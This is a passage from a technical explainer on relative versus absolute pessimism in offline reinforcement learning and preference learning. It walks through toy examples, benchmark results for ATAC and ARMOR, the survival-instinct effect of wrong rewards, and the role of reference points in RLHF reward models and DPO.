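Relative pessimism can get stuck with a terrible policy, as it did in the five-cell world when the wall was real. The same happens in the 1,000-action example if the reference is one of the lucky actions. Given the data, the lucky action's reward could be as high as 1 and the well-tried action's as low as 0.96. Switching would lose 0.04 in the worst case, so relative pessimism keeps the lucky action and gets a reward of 0.01 instead of 0.99. Absolute pessimism would choose the well-tried action from the same data.

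Xie and colleagues accept that some fixed points look unreasonable, but deny that this is a defect of the algorithm. In their view, the reference defines the learner's objective and is therefore more than a setting to tune. When the data leave uncertainty that cannot be resolved, the designer has to choose between incompatible goals, and can do so by choosing a reference.

This reply is logically correct, but it leaves the designer with a practical problem. The designer can obtain any fixed point by choosing it as the reference, but to choose the policy that absolute pessimism would select, they must first find it. They also need a reason to trust the reference, and the algorithm can't provide that reason.

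Relative pessimism is dangerous when the reference is both poor and badly covered by the data. If the lucky action had also had 10,000 trials, the data would have shown that its average reward is at most about 0.04, and relative pessimism would have switched away from it. For designers without a trusted policy, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest training a policy to imitate the data and using that as the reference. In the 1,000-action example, an exact imitation picks the well-tried action 91% of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.90, so the learner would be guaranteed at least that much.

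### Leaving the status quo

Relative pessimism's tendency to stand still has a close counterpart in economics. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory of choice for people who can't settle on a single set of probabilities. He dropped the usual assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. Instead, the person considers a set of priors, each assigning a probability to every state of the world, and prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative in this sense.

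If the priors include every way of assigning probabilities to a finite set of models, an option beats the status quo under every prior exactly when it beats the status quo in every model. An option that leads in every model also leads on average, whatever the prior. Conversely, an option that leads under every prior must lead in each model, because some priors put all their weight on a single model. With the reference as the status quo, Bewley's rule therefore permits a move exactly when relative pessimism can guarantee a gain. Relative pessimism also picks the option with the largest guaranteed lead when several qualify, a choice that inertia alone leaves open.

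## How much does the size of the uncertainty set matter?

If the uncertainty set is too large, absolute pessimism can do worse than the reference policy, whereas relative pessimism only misses possible gains. If the set is too small to contain the true model, either method can fail. Experiments on simulated robots mostly agree with this theory, but their high scores are weaker evidence than they seem because the same learners sometimes did well when trained on meaningless rewards.

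### Two settings that work in opposite directions

A larger radius α adds more models to ARMOR's uncertainty set. A larger consistency weight β keeps ATAC's critic closer to the data, which has the same effect as a smaller set. Setting β = 0 acts like an unlimited radius.

A short argument shows that raising β never loosens the fit. Fix a policy π and write L(f) for L_μ(π, f), the critic's estimate of the policy's lead. Let f₁ minimise L(f) + β₁E(f) and f₂ minimise L(f) + β₂E(f), where β₂ is larger than β₁. Then

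L(f₁) + β₁E(f₁) ≤ L(f₂) + β₁E(f₂)

L(f₂) + β₂E(f₂) ≤ L(f₁) + β₂E(f₁).

Adding the inequalities and cancelling gives (β₂ − β₁)(E(f₂) − E(f₁)) ≤ 0, so the Bellman error of f₂ is no larger than that of f₁. No critic with error at most E(f₁) has a lower L than f₁, because its total would then be lower too. Each β therefore corresponds to a radius, which for β₁ is E(f₁).

In the earlier contract example, the worst critic's value for the recorded action differed from the recorded average by 1/(2β). The equivalent radius was the square of that difference, 1/(4β²), so doubling β cut the radius to a quarter. In general, the equivalent radius varies by policy, while α is the same for all policies.

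### Three nested sets

Suppose the parcel firm considers a third scenario, M3, in which roadworks slow both option B's new order of stops and option C's detour. M1 is still the true scenario.

| Option | Value in M1 (the truth) | Value in M2 | Value in M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The firm's choice depends on which scenarios its uncertainty set contains:

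| Uncertainty set | Absolute choice | Real value | Relative choice | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | C | 4 | C | 4 |
| M1, M2 | C | 4 | B | 9 |
| M1, M2, M3 | B with probability 1/3, otherwise C | about 5.7 | Reference | 8 |

The smallest set excludes the true model. In M2, option C has both the highest value and the largest advantage over the reference, so it maximizes both objectives. The relative learner predicts that C will gain 2 over the existing route, but C actually loses 4.

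With M1 and M2 in the set, the absolute learner still chooses C and the relative one B.

Adding M3 makes the set larger than it needs to be. In M3, B trails the reference by 1 and C by 3. Any mixture that includes B or C therefore has a negative worst-case improvement, so the relative learner keeps the existing route. It gives up the extra 1 that B would have earned, but does no worse than the existing route.

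The absolute learner mixes B and C. If it picks B with probability p, it earns 4 − p in M2 and 3 + 2p in M3. The two returns are equal at p = 1/3, where the worst case is 3⅔. Including the reference in the mixture would lower that worst case. In the real world, the mixture earns 4 + 5/3, or about 5.7.

The absolute learner did better with the larger set than with the middle one only because M3 happens to be bad for C. If we add a fourth scenario in which the reference and B earn 0 and C earns 3, the absolute learner goes back to choosing C alone, which earns 4. The relative learner still keeps the reference, and no additional scenario can change its choice, because every other policy already earns less than the reference in M3.

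### Which side to err on

The relative guarantees require the uncertainty set to be large enough but don't limit how large it can be. ARMOR's guarantee requires α to be at least a constant times log(K/δ), where K is the number of candidate models, and sets no upper limit. In ATAC, a larger β means a smaller set. Its guarantee requires β to grow more slowly than the number of records n and sets no lower limit above zero.

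ARMOR's tolerance and ATAC's weight β look different partly because ARMOR sums its misfit over the records, while ATAC averages its Bellman error. Multiplying the average by β is the same as multiplying the sum by β/n, where n is the number of records. As the data grow, ARMOR's tolerance can stay fixed, but ATAC's weight on the summed error must fall towards zero. Either way, the learner tolerates a roughly fixed total of extra misfit, because even the true model or critic can fit the data that much worse than the best-fitting one.

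If the set is too small, ARMOR loses its guarantee outright, whereas ATAC's possible shortfall grows gradually with β.

In practice, nobody knows the exact limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a suitable constant for α exists but don't give its value, and a class of neural networks has no natural K for the formula. A relative learner can respond by making the set generously large. For an absolute learner, both small and large sets are risky, because a small radius can make it overestimate a bad policy and a large one can make it abandon a good one.

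A generous radius has a cost even for a relative learner, which may then keep the reference when better policies are within reach.

### The first tests: a website and a battery

Petrik and colleagues varied the size of the set by varying the amount of data, since their error limits e(s,a) shrink as samples accumulate.

The first test problem was a grid that imitates customers using a website. The columns represent how far a customer has got, and the rows represent things such as satisfaction. Actions move the customer along either direction but sometimes fail. The reference policy was the best policy that ignores the rows. The data came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random.

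Petrik and colleagues compared their approximate relative method with the policy that looks best in the estimated model and an absolutely pessimistic policy that replaces the reference only if its worst case exceeds the reference's best case. With few samples, the approximate relative method did much better than the others. It changed the reference's actions only where the model was accurate. The policy that looked best in the estimated model could be much worse than the reference.

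These results are averages over 40 runs, so they don't rule out occasional failures. They are still somewhat surprising, because the approximate method assumes the transitions for the reference's actions are known exactly, even though the reference did not collect the data here.

The second problem was trading electricity with a battery. The learner sees the battery's charge and the current price, then decides how much energy to buy or sell. Engineers understand how batteries charge, so only the movements between ten price levels were uncertain. That left ten sets of transition probabilities to estimate instead of one for each of about 1,000 state-action pairs. The reference policy came from a simplified version with three price levels. Low prices were more common in the data than high ones, so some parts of the model were much more accurate than others. The approximate relative method did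 best on average at most sample sizes, but each average covers only five runs.

### ATAC against its absolute twin

Cheng and colleagues compared the two objectives more directly in 2022. They trained ATAC and an absolute variant that differs only in the critic's objective, where the start-state value f(s₀, π) replaces L_μ. The variant is a neural-network version of PSPI, which nobody had tested before.

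The tests used 24 datasets from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets released in 2020. Twelve came from three simulated walking or running robots (hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah), and the other 12 came from four tasks for a simulated robotic hand. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. For the walking and running robots, "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" data add records from an expert, and "medium-replay" data contain varied attempts from earlier in training.

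For each dataset, Cheng and colleagues tried β = 0 and the powers of 4 from 1/256 to 256, with ten random seeds for each value. Every run began with 100 epochs of behaviour cloning, followed by 900 epochs (1.8 million updates) of the method itself.

On hopper-medium-expert, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute variant did so only for a narrow range of β. Both results use the best of nine policies saved during each run, which a user could identify only by testing them. The scores below are for the final policies, with the best β for each method. They are medians over the ten seeds, except for the behaviour-cloning scores, which come from earlier publications.

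| Dataset | Behaviour policy | ATAC (relative) | Absolute variant | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 35.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.9 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 82.6 | 114.2 | 104.9 | 6.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.6 | 53.3 | 36.8 | 36.1 |
| hopper-medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 29.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 | 11.8 |

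ATAC scored higher than the absolute variant on 17 of the 24 datasets, lower on five and the same on two. Its lead was largest on datasets that included expert records. On several other datasets, such as hopper-medium-replay, the two scored nearly the same.

The two most lopsided results have different explanations. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the best β for the absolute variant was 0, at which its critic ignores the data. Every run began with behaviour cloning, and the variant's score is close to behaviour cloning's, so it probably learned little afterwards. On hopper-medium-expert, the absolute variant's best saved policy scored 83.0, well above the behaviour policy, but the score had fallen to 46.5 by the end of training. Unstable training therefore accounts for part of the gap. ATAC's score of 111.9 on that dataset is also less impressive than it looks, since plain imitation reached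 the same score without using rewards.

### How safe was it to tune β?

Tuning still mattered for ATAC. Its best β was 1/16 on halfcheetah-medium-expert and 64 on walker2d-medium, about a thousand times as large. Cheng and colleagues found these values by running the trained policies in the simulator, which would be impossible or risky in many settings offline learning is meant for. They argue that robust policy improvement makes such tests safe.

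They also checked this directly by pooling the policies from every β, every seed and every epoch after the initial cloning. Leaving aside the human and cloned datasets discussed below, more than half of these policies beat the behaviour policy on most datasets. But on hopper-medium-expert, the median policy earned about 10% less than the behaviour policy, and a tenth of the policies earned at least 60% less. On walker2d-medium-replay, about 30% of the policies earned almost nothing.

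These figures don't contradict the theory, because they include half-trained policies and values of β that are too large. A user who raises β from 0 and stops when performance drops would avoid many of the worst results, but would still have to finish each run before testing and notice the drop in time.

As noted earlier, ATAC failed to match the human demonstrations, and the same problem occurred on the datasets that include imitations of them. In a pen-turning task, for example, the human demonstrations scored 207.8, while ATAC scored 53.1 even with its best β. A larger uncertainty set doesn't fix this when the policy class can't reproduce the recorded behaviour.

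### ARMOR with a borrowed reference

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR with a reference policy that did not collect the data. They trained the reference to imitate expert records, then gave ARMOR a different and usually weaker dataset, so that the reference would take actions missing from that dataset. They used 14 datasets: the medium and medium-replay data for the three walking and running robots, and the human and cloned data for the four hand tasks.

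Across a range of β, ARMOR was no worse than its reference on all 14 datasets and strictly better on five. It counted as no worse if the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped, a lenient standard because noisy results make overlap more likely. It counted as strictly better if its whole interval lay above the reference's.

A learner that returned the reference unchanged would also have passed the first test on all 14 datasets, so the five improvements are the better evidence that ARMOR learned something from the data. Improving on the reference was difficult because it was already close to expert level.

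The result does show that training on poor data need not make a good policy worse. On 12 of the 14 datasets, the reference policy, which imitated an expert, was strictly better than the policy ARMOR learned when its reference imitated the data instead. That learned policy scored only 1.9 on the human data for hammering a nail. With the expert imitation as its reference, ARMOR did far better on the hammering, door-opening and object-moving tasks.

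The guarantee covers only the pessimism setting. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that ARMOR's other settings still need tuning.

### Good scores from meaningless rewards

A learner can score high on these benchmarks without making good use of the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained ATAC on hopper data after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The resulting policies often did much better than both the behaviour policy and behaviour cloning, and sometimes beat policies trained on the true rewards.

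The explanation lies in pessimism and the way people collect data. Suppose every recorded reward is zero. A policy that stays among the recorded states is then certain to earn zero, while one that leaves them could earn less, so a pessimistic learner prefers to stay. In the hopper data, a recording stops when the robot falls, so the robot has to keep its balance to stay within the data. The longest runs in these data also tend to cover the most ground.

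Unlike the pessimistic learner, behaviour cloning does not plan ahead, because it copies recorded actions one at a time, including those that lead to a fall. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the rewards it is given, whether or not those rewards are correct, subject to staying within the data over the long run. The approximation improves as the learner becomes more pessimistic. The result covers ATAC, PSPI and ARMOR, so both kinds of pessimism produce what they call a survival instinct.

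"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports experiments with about 16,000 policies, trained with five methods to find out when offline RL does well despite wrong rewards. ATAC and PSPI generally did well with wrong rewards on hopper-medium and walker2d-medium, where longer runs earn more. All five methods reached expert level on the walker2d and halfcheetah expert data, because the only way to stay within an expert's data is to act like the expert. On 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat behaviour cloning.

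The effect largely disappeared on the other halfcheetah data, where every run lasts 1,000 steps and there is no fall to avoid. On that data, methods trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or behaviour cloning. Wrong rewards also led to worse results than true rewards on the medium-replay data for hopper and walker2d, which contain many different ways of staying upright.

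The survival instinct could explain much of ATAC's score of 85.6 on hopper-medium. Its score of 94.8 on halfcheetah-medium-expert is harder to explain that way, because Li and colleagues found that performance on that dataset fell as the rewards became less accurate. The large gap between ATAC and its absolute variant on halfcheetah-medium-expert is therefore better evidence for the relative objective than the hopper-medium result.

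Li and colleagues recommend training every method on wrong rewards as well as true ones, and suggest a measure of how much a dataset helps a learner regardless of reward:

best achievable return ÷ (best achievable return − lowest return with wrong rewards)

If the best achievable return is 100 and the worst of the three wrong-reward policies has a return of 80, the measure is 100/20 = 5. If that policy's return is 0, the measure is 1. If its return is 100 or more, the measure is infinite, as it was for ATAC on the hopper and walker2d expert data.

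### What later benchmark studies add

Later studies have cast doubt on comparisons between methods from different papers. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) points out that many researchers choose settings by testing policies in the simulator but don't report how many tests they ran. Their published scores therefore reflect the amount of tuning as well as the quality of the method.

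To remedy this, they fix the range of settings in advance and count the tests. For each method and dataset, they train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from that range. They then repeatedly simulate a user who must choose among eight of these policies using a limited number of trial runs. The result of any single run may be lucky or unlucky.

More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. On hopper-medium, some policies had a lower average than others but a higher best run, so a user with few trials could easily prefer them. Cheng and colleagues advise raising β until performance drops, but a few lucky runs can hide the drop.

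No method did well on all nine datasets Jackson and colleagues used. ReBRAC and IQL were the most consistent. ReBRAC penalises departures from the recorded actions, and IQL avoids evaluating actions outside the data. None of the three model-based methods they tested beat behaviour cloning on any dataset except those for walking and running robots.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, has similar findings. It covers 162,864 policies trained with ten methods on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours. In 92% of method-dataset combinations, scores varied more with the choice of settings than with the random seed. Running ten seeds, as in ATAC's tests, therefore addresses the smaller source of uncertainty. On robot-control and navigation tasks, most of the gain from tuning came within the first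 25 to 50 settings tried, but the ranking of the methods took more settings to stabilize.

Rankings also depended on the choice of datasets. When Omi and colleagues picked 10 to 15 of their 57 control datasets at random, a method other than the overall winner came first about 20–25% of the time. Imitation was more competitive than in earlier comparisons. A method that predicts short sequences of actions from demonstrations ranked first on the control tasks, and behaviour cloning trained only on the best recorded runs ranked first on Atari games. CQL, one of the methods that ATAC outscored in 2022, came last on the control tasks.

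Neither study included ATAC or ARMOR, so neither shows how these algorithms would compare with carefully tuned current methods. The 2022 comparison between ATAC and other teams' methods is especially uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the original papers. Their comparison between ATAC and its absolute variant is more reliable, since both used the same code, datasets and values of β. Repeating the original tests exactly would now take some effort, because nobody actively maintains the original D4RL code, and its successor, Minari, contains similar but not identical data.

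A way to choose settings without any tests would reduce the need for robust policy improvement. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes one such method, TOReL, which predicts from the data alone how well each setting will perform. The paper reports a strong, statistically significant correlation between predicted and actual performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the other ten, a designer who relied on the predictions could have chosen a poor setting without any warning.

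## Why does learning from preferences call for a reference point?

Learning from preferences calls for a reference point because people's comparisons show how much better one response is than another, but not how good either one is. Absolute pessimism ranks policies by their worst-case value, which depends on this unknown level of reward, so the chosen policy can change even when the data haven't. Relative pessimism avoids this problem by using the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, where the level cancels out. Researchers have fixed the level in several ways, each of which amounts to choosing a reference.

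### A constant that no comparison reveals

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves that difference alone:

[r(x,a) + c(x)] − [r(x,b) + c(x)] = r(x,a) − r(x,b)

A reward function that gives two responses rewards of 3 and 2 therefore predicts the same choices as one that gives them 103 and 102. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points this out for adding the same constant to every reward, but the constant can also differ between prompts, because people normally compare responses to the same prompt.

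The constant c(x) is harmless if developers fit one reward model and train on it. A policy doesn't choose its prompts, so the constant adds the same amount to every policy's average reward. It causes problems when a learner takes the minimum over several reward functions, each with its own constant. The KL penalty doesn't fix this, because it is the same whichever reward function is true.

Suppose the parcel firm keeps no accounts. A manager has compared the existing route with option B many times, and nobody has tried option C. M1 and M2 are now two reward functions. Both put B ahead of the existing route by 1, so the manager's comparisons can't separate them. Now add 10 to every entry of M2:

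| Option | Value in M1 (the truth) | Value in M2, plus 10 | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 14 | 4 | −4 |

Absolute pessimism picked C before the change and now picks B, because M1 has become the worst case for every option and B is the best option in M1. Relative pessimism still picks B, with the same scores. The change happened to help the absolute learner, but subtracting 10 from M2 would have been just as consistent with the comparisons, and the absolute learner would then have kept picking C.

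If the uncertainty set contains M2 with every possible constant added, the worst-case value of every option is minus infinity, so absolute pessimism can't rank them. The worst-case improvements are still 0, 1 and −4.

### Hidden references

Smaller constants lead the absolute learner to mix B and C. Suppose we add s to M2, with s between 0 and 6. A policy that picks B with probability p and C otherwise earns 4 + 5p in M1 and 4 + s − p in M2. The worst case is highest when the two are equal, at p = s/6. So by varying s, which preferences don't reveal, we can make the absolute learner choose any mixture of B and C. These mixtures are the fixed points from the earlier section, and the constant plays the role of ψ(M) in the fixed-point lemma.

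To get a usable worst-case value, a researcher has to decide what counts as zero. One option is to bound the rewards, for example between 0 and some maximum. If the uncertainty set contains every shifted copy of a reward function that fits within those bounds, the worst copy is the one whose lowest reward is 0. The learner then scores each policy by how much better it does than the worst option.

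Another is to centre the rewards. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes its scores unique by requiring them to sum to zero. A pessimist who adopts this rule scores each policy by its lead over a policy that picks options uniformly at random. In the parcel example, the rules give five different answers:

| What counts as zero in each scenario | Amounts to subtract from M1 and M2 | Choice with the best worst case |
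|---|---|---|
| The original zero | 0 and 0 | C |
| The worst option | 4 and 2 | B with probability 1/3, otherwise C |
| The average of the options | 7 and 3 | B with probability 2/3, otherwise C |
| The best option (minimax regret) | 9 and 4 | B with probability 5/6, otherwise C |
| The existing route (relative pessimism) | 8 and 2 | B |

Centring also has a defect that Savage reported in minimax regret, in that an option nobody would take can affect the choice. For example, adding a fourth option worth 0 in both scenarios lowers the averages to 5.25 and 2.25, and the probability of choosing B falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A fixed reference policy avoids this.

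### Ensembles of reward models

The same problem arises when developers train several reward models and score each response by the lowest of their scores. Suppose one model gives two responses 2 and 1, and a second model gives them 10 and 12. The lowest scores are 2 and 1, so the first response wins. Subtracting 20 from the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lowest scores become −10 and −8, so the second response wins. The choice depends only on whichever model happens to score lower overall.

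*Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls the minimum "meaningless" in this situation and adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each recorded pair. The penalty hardly affects the differences that the comparisons determine, but it does fix the constant. If the model is free to shift each prompt's rewards, the penalty is lowest when the recorded responses to that prompt have an average reward of zero, so those responses become the reference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds a similar term so that disagreement among its models reflects real uncertainty instead of arbitrary offsets.

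*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A model π trained this way implies a reward of τ log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), plus an unknown constant for each prompt. The paper's method, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the data. It centers each model's implied reward by subtracting that reward's average over the responses recorded for the same prompt in the other parts, and then takes the minimum across the models.

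PEPO has two references. The starting model π_ref appears inside the logarithm, while the policy that wrote the recorded responses sets the zero point for rewards. Barla and colleagues assume, without loss of generality, that this data policy has a true average reward of zero for each prompt. The subtraction requires only samples from the data policy, not its probabilities, which is useful because many public datasets contain responses from commercial models whose probabilities outsiders can't see.

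### Reference vectors

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, put the reference into the formula explicitly. They assume that the reward is linear: r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), where φ(x,a) is a known list of features and θ is an unknown list of weights. They fit weights θ̂ to the comparisons and keep every θ within a certain distance R of θ̂, measuring distance more strictly in directions that the comparisons have tested. The worst case over this set has a closed form:

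score(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − R × D(φ_π − v)

D(u) = √(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u)

φ_π is the average of the features over the policy's responses, and v is the reference vector. To obtain Σ, take the difference z between the features of the two responses in each recorded pair and average the matrices zzᵀ. The small number λ keeps the matrix invertible. D(u) is large if the recorded pairs seldom differed in the direction u.

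If v is the average feature vector of a reference policy, θ·(φ_π − v) is the policy's expected reward minus the reference's under the weights θ, and the score is the relative objective. Setting v = 0 gives the absolute objective.

Their example has a single prompt and two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so no comparison reveals its weight, and that weight is the unknown constant. Σ has a 1 for the second feature and zeros elsewhere. To get numbers, let λ = 0.01, R = 1 and θ̂ = (−0.25, 0.25), so that the first response looks better by 0.25:

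| Reference vector v | Penalty, first response | Penalty, second response | Score, first response | Score, second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10.05 | 10.00 | −10.05 | −10.25 |
| (1, 0), the second response | 1.00 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the first response | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.25 |

As the table shows, the learner picks the first response if v is zero and the second if v is the second response's features. Subtracting v can change the policy learned from the pessimistic score because the worst θ depends on v. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao write that subtracting a constant vector does not change the learned policy, but their claim holds when θ is fixed, because θ·v is then the same for every policy.

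With v = 0, both penalties are very large but differ by only 0.05, even though the data leave the difference in reward between the two responses uncertain by about 1. The penalties therefore have little effect on which response the learner picks. As λ shrinks, both penalties grow without limit and the gap between them goes to zero. The learner then picks the response with the higher estimated reward regardless of the uncertainty, which pessimism was supposed to prevent.

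The closed form leaves out two further limits on θ: a maximum length and a requirement that the weights sum to zero. The second limit also implicitly sets a reference point, because in this example it gives the first response, with features (1, 1), a reward of exactly 0 under every permitted θ.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) combines the KL penalty with a reference vector ν, usually set to the average features of an available policy. That policy is typically the starting model, which then has an average reward of zero. One version of the method computes a single penalty, D(φ_π − ν), for the whole policy. The other computes a penalty for each response and averages them. If a policy mixes equally between two responses whose features are the same distance from ν in opposite directions, the single penalty is zero but the averaged penalty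 is not.

Xiong and colleagues prove a tighter bound for the single penalty but note that a separate penalty for each response is easier to use in standard training. ν is one vector averaged over all prompts, so it can't cancel a different constant for each prompt unless the policy's features are averaged over prompts too. With separate penalties, a prompt with unusual features can raise the penalty on all its responses and hide the differences between them, as the first feature did in the table. A separate reference vector for each prompt would prevent this.

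### Covering a difference

The reference also changes what the data must cover. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's loss against a comparator π is at most a constant times R × D(φ_π − v). In their example, if the comparator chooses the first response, D is 10.05 with v = 0 and 1.00 with v set to the second response's feature vector. Their rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data.

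Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to rewards that need not be linear. In their setting, people compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. The uncertainty set contains every reward function under which the recorded choices are nearly as probable as under the best-fitting one. With known transitions, their algorithm chooses

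π̂ = the policy π that maximises [min over r of (J_r(π) − average of r over μ_ref)]

where μ_ref is any known distribution of trajectories. They give the same reason for the subtraction: the data limit the error in the difference between two trajectories' rewards, but not the error in a single trajectory's reward. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this argument for its own worst-case reward.

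Their coverage coefficient measures errors in differences throughout. For a reward function r and two trajectories, let e be the amount by which r misstates the difference between their true rewards. Then

C(π) = max over r of [average e between π and μ_ref] ÷ [root-mean-square e over the recorded pairs]

or 0 if that is negative. The loss against π is at most proportional to C(π)/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

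If π produces the same trajectories as μ_ref, the average difference is zero under every reward function, so C(π) is zero no matter how poor the data are. A policy close to the reference can have a small coefficient for the same reason. In this bound, unlike in ARMOR's, the comparator's error and the reference's error can cancel.

Zhan and colleagues recommend setting μ_ref to one of the two distributions that supplied the recorded pairs. C(π) is then at most the square root of the largest ratio of a trajectory's frequency under π to its frequency under the other distribution. If no trajectory is more than four times as frequent under π as under that other distribution, C(π) is at most 2.

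Their theorem also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and a maximum r_max, and its bound on the loss grows exponentially with r_max. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the bound is multiplied by 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max), which is about 150 when r_max is 5 and about 22,000 when it is 10. When one trajectory is far better, people almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is.

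Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance between their objective and ATAC's superficial because the motives differ. They subtract a reference value because preference data don't fix the reward's zero point, while Cheng and colleagues subtracted the behaviour policy's value to gain robustness. But if μ_ref comes from a policy and the transitions are known, Zhan and colleagues' objective is exactly relative pessimism, and everything that follows from the definition applies to it.

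The match is only partial when the transitions are unknown. The extended algorithm then searches for the worst transitions for π as well as the worst reward, but keeps the reference trajectories fixed. Errors in the transitions therefore cannot cancel, so the algorithm's pessimism is relative for rewards but absolute for transitions. The bound gains a term for the transition error under π, and this term remains even when π is the reference policy. Language models don't have this problem because their transitions are known.

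Comparing whole trajectories also makes coverage harder to achieve. Suppose a task has two steps with actions a and b at each, and the data contain only the sequences a-b and b-a, equally often. Each action appears half the time at each step, so a policy that always plays a has a frequency ratio of only 2 at every step. Suppose also that a earns either 1 more than b at both steps or 1 less at both. The sequences a-b and b-a have equal totals either way, so no number of comparisons between them shows whether a-a or b-b is better. If the data included the reward at each step, one record of each sequence would be enough to tell.

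Zhan and colleagues prove more generally that, even when the reward is a sum over steps and the data cover each step well, it can be impossible to learn a good policy from comparisons of whole trajectories. A coverage ratio of 2 at each step can become 2²⁰, or about a million, over a trajectory of 20 steps.

The same reasoning helps to choose new comparisons when more can be collected. *OPRIDE* trains several value functions and has people compare the two trajectories for which two of those functions disagree most about the difference in value. Functions that differ only by a constant agree on that difference, so they do not prompt a comparison.

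### Two precursors

Researchers met both objectives in problems with unknown rewards well before RLHF. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, consider a learner that knows the transitions and watches an expert, but never sees a reward. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with nonnegative weights w that add up to 1. They choose the policy that maximises

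min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

where μ(π) and μ_E are the expected discounted feature totals of the policy and the expert. This is relative pessimism with the expert as the reference, so the maximum is never negative.

The learner can also do much better than the expert, because it knows from the nonnegative weights which features are good. In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used an expert that drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, causing 2.23 collisions per second. An earlier algorithm that matched the expert's feature totals copied this behaviour. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed without collisions.

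If nobody knows whether a feature is good or bad, they advise including both the feature and its negative. Any departure from the expert's totals then looks harmful under some weights, so the maximum is zero and the learner imitates the expert. Relative pessimism stops improving in the same way at any fixed point.

For cases without an expert, they set μ_E to zero, which gives absolute pessimism and makes the choice of zero on each feature's scale matter. Their simulator gives 1/2 for each moment without a collision and 0 for a collision, and it gives 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three speeds. Speed never scores below 1/2, so a car that avoids collisions and stays on the road cannot improve its worst case by taking risks to go faster. Subtracting 1/2 from every speed score would change all policies' values equally under any given weights, but speed would then be the lowest feature at medium speed,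 and a worst-case learner would accept some collisions to raise it. With an expert as the reference, the 1/2 would cancel.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) faced the problem of the arbitrary zero in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and infer a range of possible true rewards from it. In their main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target over dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. The robot samples reward weights that fit the designer's reward and plans for the worst of them.

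They prove that adding a constant vector to all the features in the training environment leaves the inferred range of rewards unchanged, but find that it can change the cautious plan. If one of two actions has all its features set to zero, a worst-case planner picks that action unless the other is better under every sampled reward. They conclude that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative" and need a reference point. A 2023 follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, also lists comparing with baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

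Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references:

- **The starting state.** A robot that is very unsure about the rewards stays where it is.
- **The average features from training.** An unsure robot tries to reproduce what it would have done in the training environment.
- **All possible trajectories.** The planner subtracts the logarithm of the sum of e^reward over every trajectory. This is a smooth version of the highest reward available, so the criterion resembles minimax regret.

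The training features worked best in preliminary tests. The researchers suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it knew. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation.

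## How does the reference term enter the training of language models?

In language model training, the reference term becomes a supervised loss on the reference policy's responses. This loss falls as the model gives those responses higher probability, and developers already use it to teach models to imitate example answers. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive the loss from relative pessimism and add it to direct preference optimization (DPO).

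### From worst-case improvement to a supervised loss

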